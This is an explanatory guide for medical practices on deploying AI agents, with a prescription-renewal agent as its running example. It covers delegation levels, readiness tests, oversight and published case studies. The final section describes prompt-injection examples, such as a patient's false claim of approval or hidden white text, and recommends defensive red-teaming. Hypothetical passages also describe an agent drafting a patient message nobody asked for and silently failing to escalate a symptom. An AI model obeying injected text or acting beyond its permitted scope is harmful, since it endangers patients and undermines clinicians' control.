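# Agentic AI in clinical practices: assessing readiness, running pilots, and whether to exclude irreversible decisions

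## What AI agents do in a clinical practice

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools. In a medical practice, these are mostly tools the staff already use, such as the patient record, the appointment book, the messaging system and the link to the pharmacy. An agent that handles prescription refill requests can look up the patient, check the dose, write the prescription and file a note of what it did. Older software could help with any one of these steps, but an agent carries out all of them and adjusts each step according to what it found in the previous one.

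By 2026, American health systems had begun using AI agents, mostly for summaries, scheduling and paperwork, and vendors were selling agents that handle prescription refills. Anyone who runs a practice therefore has to decide which tasks to give them and who will check their work for errors.

### What counts as an agent

Clinics have used AI for years without using agents. A risk score uses facts about a patient to estimate, for example, their chance of returning to hospital within 30 days, and a clinician decides what to do about it. A note-writing tool turns the audio of a consultation into a draft note. A basic chatbot answers questions but changes nothing outside the conversation.

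The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) writes guidance for developers and health systems. Its framework for testing agents, *Agentic AI*, covers software that uses tools over several steps, keeps track of its progress, or recommends and carries out actions in a workflow. It excludes static predictive models, one-shot summaries and chatbots that do not act on other systems. Ardic (2026), a review of clinical agents, distinguishes them by their ability to plan towards a goal, use tools and adjust to intermediate results. The review deliberately leaves human oversight off this list because it is a safeguard that people add, so the same agent can run under close supervision in one clinic and almost none in another.

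A product's name is a poor guide to whether it is an agent. Oracle (2026) sells a "Clinical AI Agent", but the new function it added for hospital wards and emergency departments in March 2026 was drafting notes. Epic (2026), the largest American vendor of hospital record systems, says its note-writing tool also queues up orders, which makes it somewhat closer to an agent. A practice will learn more by asking the vendor which systems the software can change, and whether it can change them before a person has reviewed the change.

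### The record, and permission to change it

The electronic health record is the database where a practice keeps diagnoses, medicines, allergies, test results, letters and visit notes, and clinicians also use it to order tests and send prescriptions. How much of the record an agent can see matters. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on prescription renewals, compared a full record with the dispensing history that pharmacies share. The dispensing history shows what the patient collected. The full record may also show falling kidney function, a recent pregnancy, or a discharge summary saying that a hospital stopped a drug that still looks active at the pharmacy.

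Read access lets an agent look up information, while write access lets it add or change entries and, if the permission covers prescribing, send prescriptions. A practice can grant the two separately, so that an agent can read the whole record and draft messages but cannot sign a prescription. Withholding the permission is a firmer limit than telling the agent not to send prescriptions, because an agent may fail to follow an instruction but has no means of sending a prescription without the permission.

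Epic's agents can now also work outside the patient record, reading information and performing tasks in other companies' applications, according to *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026). Epic plans connections in both directions for 2027, according to *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026). At the time of that report, developers were still asking which tasks outside software will be able to perform and who will control its access.

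### One renewal, step by step

A hypothetical primary care practice has eight clinicians and receives 120 prescription renewal requests each working day, or 15 per clinician. It is considering using an AI agent to handle them. One morning, a patient with type 2 diabetes asks through the patient portal for another three months of metformin.

1. The request arrives, and the agent matches it to a patient and to a medicine on that patient's current list. If the match fails, or if the patient has added that the tablets are making her ill, a member of staff should take over.
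2. The agent reads the record: medicines, allergies, diagnoses, recent letters. Suppose a hospital halved the dose three weeks ago and nobody updated the medicines list. An agent that reads the list and skips the letter will renew the old dose. A nurse who keeps the list up to date prevents that error before the agent ever runs.
3. It checks the last blood test and the dose. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so a dose that suited this patient two years ago may be too high now. The practice has told the agent to proceed only if a kidney test from the past year shows a result above a set level. If the test is too old or the result too low, the request goes to a clinician with the reason attached.
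4. It prepares the prescription. In one design the draft waits in a queue until a clinician approves it. In the other the agent sends it straight to the pharmacy.
5. The pharmacy fills the prescription. A pharmacist may query it, and the practice can still cancel it, but only until the patient collects the tablets and starts taking them.
6. The agent writes to the record what it sent and which test result it relied on, and tells the patient. A clinician can review the entry later. If the entry is wrong and nobody does, the next person to open the record will probably take it as fact.

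CHAI notes that agents often plan their steps as they go, so nobody can write down one correct path in advance. It adds that tasks with a path people can write down are narrower and easier to monitor. Most renewals have such a path. The harder ones depend on a fact in a letter or in a remark from the patient.

Clinicians also review prescription renewals less carefully than the list might suggest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy observed that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of renewals with limited review of each patient's recent tests, though there is little national data on how closely clinicians look.

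### Approving each action, or watching the stream

Step 4 can follow one of two forms of oversight. Under human-confirmed execution, the agent prepares actions and a clinician approves each one before it takes effect, which people in the field call keeping a human in the loop. Under bounded delegated action, the agent acts within limits the practice has set in advance, while someone monitors completed actions through logs, alerts and a sample of cases. Delegation here means letting an agent carry out an action without a clinician approving that particular case first. Graded scales of autonomy make finer distinctions.

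In the hypothetical practice, clinicians would spend two hours a day approving every request at one minute each. If they instead reviewed one in ten completed renewals at three minutes each, they would spend 36 minutes a day, but the other 108 prescriptions would go out without anyone checking them.

Approval can stop an error before it reaches the patient, provided the clinician notices it. Monitoring the agent's actions finds errors only afterwards, which helps if there is still time to correct them. But someone who reviews a week of renewals may see that the agent has misread the same kind of letter nine times, a pattern that eight clinicians approving single cases could easily miss. Both methods require a log of what the agent did and what information it used, and CHAI lists such logs among the practices that apply to every healthcare agent.

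### What people in the field reported in 2025

For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025 to find out how much of this was happening. The interviewees developed healthcare AI, installed it in clinics, or used it there. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and the researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

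The interviewees disagreed about what "agentic" means. Developers tended to describe systems that break a task into parts, plan, and use tools. Those closer to patients meant something more limited, the automation of a workflow with concrete steps. One placed systems on a spectrum that starts with passive listening. Another would not call most current products agentic, because they do a single task rather than chaining several together. A professor of medicine called the term a buzzword and joked that people promised agents in 2025 would do whatever language models could not do in 2024. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that this confusion lets developers call the product a mere tool and hospitals point to the vendor's promises, while the clinician remains liable either way.

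Interviewees agreed far more about practice, and nearly all said that deployed systems needed continuing human oversight. "There's always a physician in the loop," said one, who rated current systems as "0% autonomous". This was partly because the systems are sometimes wrong and partly because the clinician is legally responsible for the outcome. Interviewees saw agents succeeding in documentation, billing, scheduling and prior authorisation (an insurer's agreement to pay before treatment goes ahead). A person checked software that came closer to treatment. One interviewee described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cut a clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

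Twenty interviews can show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. The participants were mostly researchers, students and executives, and the study lists only two as clinical end users, a nurse practitioner and a medical student. The study did not count deployments, so the conclusion that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical care is based on what the participants knew of.

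### Uses in late 2026

A year later, the most common use is still preparing information for a person to read. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that more than 300 healthcare organisations use Epic's record summaries. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes "autonomous" agents at two health systems, but these also mostly produce summaries, for pharmacists checking orders and nurses arranging transfers. ECU Health, in North Carolina, says its transfer agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week. It also reports no invented statements since launch, though that result depends on how thoroughly anyone checked for them.

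Scheduling has been delegated more fully. In April athenahealth, which sells record software to outpatient practices, was rolling out a feature that texts patients when an appointment opens up and gives each five minutes to claim it. "This is totally automatic," an executive said in Healthcare Innovation's *Athenahealth Adding Agentic AI Patient Engagement Features* (2026). A fixed rule could do much the same, so "agentic" overstates what the feature does. At Advocate Health, agents handle parts of infusion scheduling and message patients before treatment.

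For patient messages, it matters a great deal who reads the AI's text before anyone relies on it. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, the software drafts a note explaining a test result, and the clinician edits it. Vanderbilt Health has given patients an assistant that asks follow-up questions and helps them write to their care team. Epic's Ask Emmie goes further and answers patients' health questions itself, using their records. Sutter Health began using it in March, and others followed. Community Health Network reported 73% fewer billing-related messages to staff in the first weeks of use, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of medical answers.

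TechTarget reported that Summit Health, in New Jersey, had cut the time it takes to submit prior authorisation requests for medicines by 42% with Epic's billing assistant. Four health systems also check insurers' requirements in real time from inside the record, but this uses a standard data link and may not involve an agent. Epic reports that its software identifies unexpected findings in radiology reports at The Christ Hospital and prompts follow-up. The hospital detects 69% of lung cancers early, against a national average of 46%, but comparing one hospital with the whole country cannot show how much of the difference is due to the software.

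Prescription renewals are at an earlier stage. MUSC Health, in South Carolina, has extended its voice agent, which is linked to its record system, to pharmacy work, according to Pennic (2026) in *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent "Emily" to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*. Amazon's agent for appointments and refills was on general sale by November, according to Pennic (2026) in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*, but this doesn't show how many clinics use it.

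Many other uses of agents are still plans or early releases. Epic's Agent Factory, which lets health systems build their own agents, has early adopters and will be widely available in 2027. Billing software that completes coding and appeals by itself is still a goal. Epic is also exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). Oura, which makes smart rings, plans to buy an AI-based primary care company, and *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) quotes a wearables executive on the prospect of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors".

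Some parts of the interviewees' account are now more outdated than others. Software now fills appointments and answers patients without a clinician approving each case. Treatment decisions have changed less. The clearest change is Utah's programme, which the state described as the first to let an AI system take part legally in decisions about prescription renewals (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026), but physicians reviewed every renewal in the first phase. Research lags behind the products. Ardic, writing in November 2026, found mostly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual frameworks, with few prospective studies of agents in routine care.

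The invented practice could probably buy a renewal agent this winter. Before letting it send a prescription, the clinicians have to decide whether the practice is ready, meaning that it has the data, people, rules and fallback arrangements to use this agent safely for this task. They also have to agree on which decisions should stay with people, however well the agent performs.

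## Levels of delegation, from advice to unsupervised action

A practice has delegated an action to an agent unless a clinician approved it for the individual patient, before it was taken, and with current information. A medical director who signs a protocol for metformin renewals has approved a rule, so each renewal the agent sends under that rule is still delegated. Checking the renewals the next morning is too late because they have already been sent. The original prescription is not enough either, because the doctor who started a patient on metformin two years ago did not have this year's kidney test.

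The hypothetical practice is choosing between human-confirmed execution and bounded delegated action, which lie on either side of this line. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) places both on a five-level scale. The table applies that scale to a metformin request at the practice.

| Level | What the agent does | Who releases the prescription |
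|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows the last kidney test next to the request | A clinician, who also writes it |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends renewing at the same dose | A clinician, who also writes it |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares a prescription that is ready to send | A clinician, by approving this prescription |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Sends the prescription if the case falls inside limits fixed in advance | The agent |
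| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages the diabetes over months, ordering tests and changing doses as results arrive | The agent |

Liu and Liu assign a level mainly by whether the agent has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorises each case. They also describe each arrangement by how strongly the agent influences the decision, how far into the future its actions reach, and how much its scope can adapt. They treat greater autonomy as optional, and say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

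### The two boundaries

At A1 the agent gives advice, and at A2 it prepares something that a computer system can execute, though the difference can look small on screen. A clinician who agrees with advice still has to choose the drug, dose and quantity, and may notice while doing so that the hospital halved the dose, whereas a prepared prescription can be approved with one click. Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary, and at A2 they require authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. For renewals, that rules out treating silence as consent, hiding the kidney result on the approval screen, or letting one button approve forty prescriptions at once.

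The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary, after which nobody authorises individual cases as they arise. Clinicians set limits for the agent instead of judging each patient, so a mistake in a limit affects everyone who falls inside it. For example, if the practice sets its kidney threshold too low, the agent will repeat the error for every patient it affects until somebody notices.

A draft bill of 24 November from Utah's AI office and a state legislator would draw a legal line in the same place, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The bill sorts clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, which covers A0, A1 and A2. A directive system, much like A3, follows an approved written protocol and acts before a provider reviews the output. An integrated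 autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a special agreement with the state.

### Why a product does not have a level

Liu and Liu assign a level to each pair of task and action within a workflow, and one product usually covers several pairs. The hypothetical renewal agent works at A0 when it displays a test result, at A1 when it recommends a dose, and at A2 or A3 when it handles the prescription itself. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, mentions a real product with a similar mix, Epic's "Chart with Art". It can query clinical data by itself, which is informational support, and pre-fill order sets, which is A2 if a clinician has to approve them.

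Changing a workflow setting can change the level of delegation even when the software stays the same. If the practice lets prepared prescriptions go out automatically when nobody has responded after four hours, it has moved from A2 to A3. The level can also differ between patients. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that an AI system act alone on some cases and support clinicians on others, according to set criteria. For example, the practice could let its agent send metformin prescriptions for patients with stable kidney results and only prepare them for everyone else.

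The level of delegation also depends on who reads the output. A record summary is A0 when a nurse reads it and decides what to do. If a second agent reads the summary and sends prescriptions based on it, an omission can reach the pharmacy without any person reviewing it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that each agent in such a chain treats what it receives as authoritative.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately for robots in clinics: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without human input, and who approves risky actions and is responsible for them. A single label for all four would hide the differences between them.

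### The scope of permitted actions

Once a practice has split the work into tasks and actions, it can write down what the agent may do with each. Liu and Liu call this record an automation scope of practice, a term that echoes the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) explains how to write one. The institution divides the workflow into tasks and gives each a provisional tier, based on the clinical risk, the time pressure, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task depends on a physician's judgement. It then considers whether severe or irreversible harm, uncertainty or possible bias in the results calls for closer review. Finally, it names who may act on the output, who supervises, and when a case needs a second reviewer.

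A first version for the hypothetical practice could look like this. The limits are invented.

| Action | Permission | Conditions | When the agent hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the request to a patient and read the record | A0 | Registered adults; data no more than ten minutes old | No clear match: front desk |
| Prepare a renewal | A2 | Same medicine, dose and quantity as the last prescription a clinician signed | Anything differs: clinician |
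| Send a metformin renewal | A2 at first; A3 if the evidence supports it | Type 2 diabetes; same dose for six months; kidney test from the past year above the set level; no unread hospital letter | A condition fails or the patient mentions a symptom: clinician, same day |
| Tell the patient that the prescription is at the pharmacy | A3 | Fixed wording, only after sending | The patient replies: staff |
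| Start, stop or change a medicine; refuse or close a request | None | None | Always: clinician |

A complete version would also state which software version is running, whom to tell when the agent fails, and who is legally responsible for it. Nonalgorithmic reports that Utah's draft would require hospitals to record all of this for every AI tool.

The record of an agent's permissions works best as a list of what it may do, with everything else forbidden. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an inbox agent that is permitted to route messages. While routing one, it infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested. A list of prohibited actions would probably not have included this one. The guide recommends giving an agent access only to the parts of the patient record that its task requires.

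Permissions should also tighten when circumstances change. Pan and colleagues move a task to a stricter tier when the patient is unstable, when data are incomplete, when the case falls outside the tool's validated setting, or when an error would be hard to reverse. If the feed of hospital letters fails, an agent that normally sends metformin prescriptions should go back to preparing them for approval until the feed returns.

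Pan and colleagues take a more cautious approach to medicines than the one in the invented table. Their examples of conditional delegation are follow-up scheduling, monitoring reminders and low-risk triage of stable outpatients. When software flags a concern about kidney function and dose, they want a clinician to verify it, with a pharmacist's help where relevant. The hypothetical practice would do that too. But neither arrangement includes a check for patients the agent should have flagged but didn't.

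### The safety case

A level describes who has authority over an action, not whether the action is safe. Texting a patient about a free appointment slot at A3 is less dangerous than preparing a chemotherapy dose at A2. Liu and Liu likewise say that their examples illustrate how to classify systems and do not establish that any of them is reliable.

Liu and Liu therefore add an autonomy safety case, which links an agent's authority to evidence from the place where it works and to the remaining risks. The hypothetical practice might claim that its agent can safely send metformin to adults with stable kidney results. Much of the evidence would have to come from the practice itself, because an agent that reads one hospital's letters well may misread letters that arrive as scanned faxes. One remaining risk is that a specialist changed a dose by telephone and nobody wrote it down. The practice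 would record who accepted that risk and what would make it withdraw the permission. Liu and Liu propose controls for withholding, downgrading or suspending an action once the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

Good test results may not be enough to justify giving a machine authority to act. For machines that act physically on patients, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) also bases limits on that authority on whether people could detect, interrupt and recover from a plausible failure.

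### Capability and permission

A vendor's demonstration shows what an agent can do, but the practice still has to decide what to allow. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate capability and permission on separate scales. They work at ExxonMobil, so their examples come from the oil industry. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns results when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Permission runs from A1, where a person starts every task, to A5, where people set policies and the agent makes the decisions. An agent's capability sets the highest permission level it could have. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the company chooses a lower one. If even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

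ExxonMobil gives two systems less autonomy than their capabilities allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job from a stated goal (C4), but a person supervises it and approves consequential repairs (A3), because a careless repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks with software tools (C3), but the company lets it give only advice (A2), because its conclusions can't be checked against an independent right answer and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues explain the company's reasoning but don't compare accident rates with those under looser rules, so their examples can't show that the restrictions prevented harm.

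Medicine already separates capability from authority for its staff. A new nurse may know how to adjust an insulin dose and still need a doctor's signature. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* makes the same distinction for software, which can be highly capable and have little authority if a clinician must approve each action. The separation is useful when a vendor upgrades the underlying model, as vendors now do every few months. The agent may become more capable overnight, but its permissions stay the same until the practice changes them.

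The ceiling suits simple software less well. Athenahealth's feature for filling cancelled appointments needs little intelligence, yet it texts patients without anyone approving each message. Zheng and colleagues would cap a tool with so little capability at A1, where agents start nothing on their own. It is clearly A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, which is based on the software's authority rather than its capability.

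### The same agent on four scales

Two surveys of medical agents use other scales. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has four levels: the agent suggests (A0), drafts for sign-off (A1), acts through gates such as rule checks (A2), or completes multi-step tasks alone (A3). *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about medical imaging, has three. An assisted agent answers queries or fills in templates, and clinicians confirm every decision. A cooperative agent breaks a task into parts and uses tools, but a clinician reviews the result before any clinical action. A fully autonomous agent runs a whole workflow and calls on a person only for exceptions.

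None of these papers classifies the hypothetical renewal agent, but their definitions place it as follows.

| What the agent does | Liu and Liu | Zheng and colleagues (permission) | Xu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a renewal | A1 | A2 | A0 | Assisted |
| Prepares the prescription for a clinician to approve | A2 | A3 | A1 | Cooperative |
| Sends the prescription within fixed limits | A3 | A3 or A4 | A2 or A3 | Between cooperative and fully autonomous |
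| Manages the diabetes over months | A4 | A4 or A5 | A3 | Fully autonomous |

A vendor who describes a product as "A2" could mean that a clinician approves each prescription, that the agent only gives advice, or that it sends prescriptions after an automatic check. A practice should ask the vendor to explain in words which of these it means.

Some of the disagreement is about more than labels. Zheng and colleagues allow an agent at A3 to act with human approval, or without it if someone can reverse the action or limit the damage, so the delegation boundary falls within A3. Sending a metformin prescription belongs at A3 if the practice can cancel a wrong one in time, and at A4 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues' scale has no obvious place for an agent that does one narrow job alone. They say that no current system is fully autonomous, which can be true even though practices already delegate a good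 deal of appointment scheduling.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* ranks two systems in the opposite order from Liu and Liu. The guide puts software that updates the medication list, with a clinician approving every change, at the far end of its spectrum, labelled "fully agentic". It puts an agent that submits prior authorisation requests to insurers without case-by-case review one step earlier. Liu and Liu's definitions would make the medication software A2 and the insurance agent A3. The guide considers what the software can change, while Liu and Liu consider who approved the change. A practice needs to know both, and the guide says that risk doesn't rise steadily along its spectrum. It would require approval of every order and every medication change, which would keep the renewal agent at A2.

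### Hard cases

Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same level to the same system. People are likely to disagree when the daily routine differs from the formal arrangement. Suppose the renewal agent prepares each prescription with the approval box already ticked, and clinicians sign nearly all of them. If a prescription goes out unless someone unticks the box, nobody has explicitly authorised it, and the arrangement is A3. Utah's draft takes a similar approach. Nonalgorithmic reports that, under the draft, an output that goes ahead unless the clinician stops it would not count as meaningfully reviewed.

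If the clinician does have to sign, the arrangement is A2 on paper, but it is A2 in practice only if the sign-off is "informed", as Liu and Liu's definition requires. If the log shows that clinicians get through the day's 120 requests in ten minutes, they are spending an average of five seconds on each prescription. According to Nonalgorithmic, a review does not count under Utah's draft if overload, haste or missing facts keep the clinician from judging the output. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats a rejection rate near zero as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, though a very accurate agent would produce the same figure. The level could also change during the day as clinicians get tired. The practice can keep calling the arrangement A2, but it should ask for the same evidence it would want before allowing A3.

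An agent that ranks the queue can be A1 or A3, depending on who sets the final order. If it puts a suggested priority beside each request and a nurse sets the order, it is giving advice, which is A1. If it rearranges the worklist itself, it has carried out an action that nobody approved for the patient at the bottom, which is A3, even though it sends nothing and every request still goes to a clinician. On a day when the clinicians get through 100 of the 120 requests, the ranking determines which 20 patients wait. A day's delay is harmless for most of them, but not for someone about to run out of insulin. Pan and colleagues also count bounded triage support as conditionally delegated. They limit it to low-risk cases, such as stable outpatient referrals, and send higher-risk ones to a clinician. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* makes human approval optional for routing a message to a clinical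 queue, which would be too loose for a queue the clinicians cannot finish.

An agent's decision not to escalate is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a patient asks for more metformin and adds that she has been breathless since Tuesday. The agent decides that no clinician needs to see the remark and prepares the renewal without it. The renewal is A2 because a clinician approves it, but the decision to leave out the breathlessness is A3 because nobody approved it. If the agent instead sends a standard message and closes the request, there is no prescription to approve, and reviewing one in ten completed renewals would never find the case. Pan and colleagues say that software should never decide to withhold urgent care, but an agent that misses the urgency has in effect done so. The scope of permitted actions therefore has to include closing, deferring and staying silent, and reviewers have to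 sample the requests that the agent did not pass on.

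## Assessing whether a practice is ready

Readiness depends on the agent and the task as well as the practice, so no practice is ready for AI in general. The hypothetical practice may be ready now for an agent that texts patients about available appointments, but a year away from letting one send metformin prescriptions. It would have to assess itself again if it switched to a renewal agent that cannot open scanned letters, even though nothing in the practice had changed. Readiness can also lapse, for example if the nurse who kept the medicines lists up to date leaves.

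The assessment covers each permitted action separately. Little of it depends on how good the model is, as a large hospital group found when it installed its own agent.

### The adverse-event agent at Mass General Brigham

*A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Mass General Brigham that searches patients' notes for side effects of cancer treatment. The drugs, immune checkpoint inhibitors, help the immune system attack tumours, but sometimes they also cause it to attack healthy organs weeks or months later. Doctors usually record the symptoms in free text, where they are easy to miss. At five each morning, the agent collects new notes on patients treated in the past year. A language model suggests whether a side effect has occurred and how severe it is, and shows the supporting evidence. Staff check the results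 and use them to enrol patients in a biobank, which stores samples for research. The agent does not place orders or write to patients, so it sits near A1 on Liu and Liu's scale.

Gallifant and colleagues report that more than 80% of their effort went into putting the system to work, and the rest into the model and its prompts. They do not explain how they measured the split, and their 80% includes validating the model, which other teams might count as model development. The figure is an experienced team's estimate, but it matters to a practice that buys an agent, because the vendor does the work on the model and much of the remaining work has to be done with the practice's own records and staff.

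Between June and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 21 people (eight technical, eight operational and five clinical) who had worked on the project or used its output. From the transcripts, they identified five tasks that took most of the effort and called them "heavy lifts".

Data integration was the largest engineering problem. The team had planned to analyse notes as doctors wrote them, but then realised that the biobank had 96 hours to register a patient, so a copy of the records that the hospital refreshed every 24 to 36 hours was enough. Gallifant and colleagues recommend starting with daily batches and applying for security approvals on the first day, because those can take months. Their advice amounts to matching the freshness of the data to the task. Prescription renewals need current data, because an agent that reads yesterday's copy will miss a dose reduction the hospital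 made this morning. Walsh, in *5 ‘heavy lifts’ of deploying AI agents*, quotes Gallifant, now an engineer at Phare Health, as saying that data integration takes "far more effort than most people expect".

The team needed reliably labelled notes to validate the model, and producing them took about six months. Two people labelled each note, and an oncologist settled disagreements. Later projects can address this with strict labelling rules, trained labellers and a staged rollout.

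The agent's economic value was hard to estimate. Processing 100 notes costs about $2, but that excludes the cost of staff to check the output and repeat the tests after each upgrade. Gallifant and colleagues advise separating fixed costs from those that grow with use, and budgeting for monitoring as a running cost. They also found that saving a tenth of a clinician's time on a task does not necessarily cut its cost by a tenth.

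The fourth task was managing drift, a change in the agent's behaviour or in its incoming data after launch. The team kept the agent on one exact model version. It proposed re-scoring the agent every week on the same labelled notes and having a person check 20 notes a day. It also proposed an alert if the main accuracy score fell by 5% in relative terms or if disagreement with human reviewers rose by ten percentage points. The team had not yet evaluated these thresholds.

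The hospital group set up a governance board with clinical, legal, security, patient experience and finance members. Each project has a chart showing who does the work on each decision, who is accountable for it, and whom they must consult and inform. Monthly or ad hoc meetings worked better than quarterly ones because vendors release new models so often.

Everyone interviewed had worked on the same project, which its builders judged a success. The study therefore describes well where the effort went, but it cannot show which omissions cause other projects to fail.

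### Eight conditions and a test for each

The hypothetical practice can turn these lessons and other bodies' published guidance into eight conditions. The tests in the table are invented, and each applies to sending metformin prescriptions without case-by-case approval (A3).

| Condition | The practice passes if |
|---|---|
| Data and record integration | On 50 recent requests, the agent finds the current medicines list, the latest kidney test and every hospital letter from the past six months, and it stops when a data feed fails |
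| Clinical owner | One named clinician, with a named deputy, can suspend the agent without asking anyone, and the front desk knows who they are |
| Staff time | The rota has enough hours for reviews and handed-over requests on the busiest day of the week |
| Access, logs and hostile text | The record system blocks prescriptions outside the agreed limits, staff can reconstruct any renewal from the log, and planted instructions have no effect |
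| Manual fallback | With the agent switched off without warning, staff clear a full day's requests by the usual deadline |
| Contract, insurance and legal status | The practice has written confirmation of all three for this agent at this level of delegation |
| Incident reporting | A staged error reported by a receptionist or pharmacist reaches the owner the same day |
| Baseline | Two clinicians have checked a sample of renewals from before the agent arrived and recorded the errors |

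The data test uses the practice's own requests because a vendor's demonstration runs on tidy records. A practice can fail it for reasons unrelated to the software. If eight of the 50 medicines lists are out of date, the practice has to correct its lists before any agent can use them safely.

An owner matters because agents are now easy to create. CHAI (2026) reports that one health system found about three times as many agents built in its approved low-code tools as uses that had passed formal review. No reviewer had asked who would switch off the others. In a hospital, the owner may be a chief medical information officer. In a practice of eight, it will be a doctor with a full list of patients, who will need time set aside for the role. Margaret Lozovatsky, chief medical information officer at the American Medical Association (AMA), says that "clinical decision-making must still lie with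 clinicians". That is easier to put into practice when staff know which clinician is responsible.

Staff time is easy to underestimate because the agent hands the difficult requests to clinicians. Suppose the practice starts with human-confirmed execution and the agent hands over 30% of its 120 daily requests. If clinicians spend four minutes on each of those 36 and one minute approving each of the other 84, they need 228 minutes a day, nearly twice the two hours it would take to approve all 120. The practice still saves time if a renewal takes three minutes on average without the agent, since 120 of them would take six hours. But a rota that allowed only two hours would be too short from the first day, and clinicians would make up the difference by reading faster.

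A successful agent is more likely to erode the fallback than any other condition. Once renewals take four hours a day instead of six, someone will book appointments into the other two. Staff can also lose skill. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, says that autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s led to missed warnings, too much trust in the machine and a loss of manual skill, until the industry redesigned its systems and training. A clinician who hasn't handled a renewal from scratch for a year will be slower at it, so the practice should repeat the switch-off test, perhaps every quarter. It also needs a list of the requests the agent had started but not finished when it stopped. Otherwise staff will renew some prescriptions twice and miss others.

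The practice should check that the contract names the model version, requires notice before any change, and lets the practice keep the old version while it repeats its tests. Gallifant and colleagues note that an unannounced upgrade can invalidate earlier safety evidence. The malpractice insurer should confirm in writing that the policy covers prescriptions that no clinician approved individually. The practice also needs written confirmation that the law lets an agent renew prescriptions, which a practice outside Utah cannot assume. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the AMA published its view in late October of how to divide responsibility among the parties when an agent causes harm. As a physicians' association, the AMA has a stake in who pays, and its framework does not bind a court or an insurer.

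AHRQ recommends defining what counts as an AI-related safety event and adding categories for it to the incident reporting system. If an agent made the same metformin dosing mistake for five patients, an ordinary incident form would record each one as a prescribing error, and the doctor named on the prescription would get the blame. Nobody would notice that the agent had repeated the mistake. Pharmacists and patients will spot many of the errors first, so people outside the practice must also be able to report them.

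The practice has to measure its own baseline before launch, because little national data exists on how closely clinicians look at renewals. Without a baseline, it will have no way to tell later whether the agent made renewals safer or more dangerous. Two clinicians could each check the same 300 past renewals for wrong doses, overdue blood tests and drugs that a hospital had stopped. At three minutes per check, that takes 30 hours in all. If they find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, using the statistical rule of thumb of three divided by the sample size. In this practice that would be roughly one serious error a day. The practice should therefore compare the agent with the whole range of possible error rates, not a single figure.

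### Access and hostile text

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. For example, a patient could write in a renewal request that the doctor has already approved twelve months of every medicine, or someone could hide a similar line in white type in an attached document. Ordinary text can cause the same problem. If a hospital letter tells the doctor to "please increase to 1 g twice daily", an agent might act on it even though the agent's scope forbids any change of dose.

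Gallifant and colleagues warn that injected text can turn a narrow agent into an unrestricted text generator. They call for continuous red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, and their hazard analysis included documents altered to mislead the agent. A small practice can do this on a modest scale by planting twenty or thirty messages in a test copy of the record.

The hypothetical practice could also have its record system reject any prescription from the agent whose drug, dose or quantity differs from the last one a clinician signed. An injected instruction could not then change a dose, even if the model followed it. It could still lead the agent to renew a drug that the patient should have stopped, or to close a request that a doctor needed to see, so the practice needs to use its planted messages to test for both.

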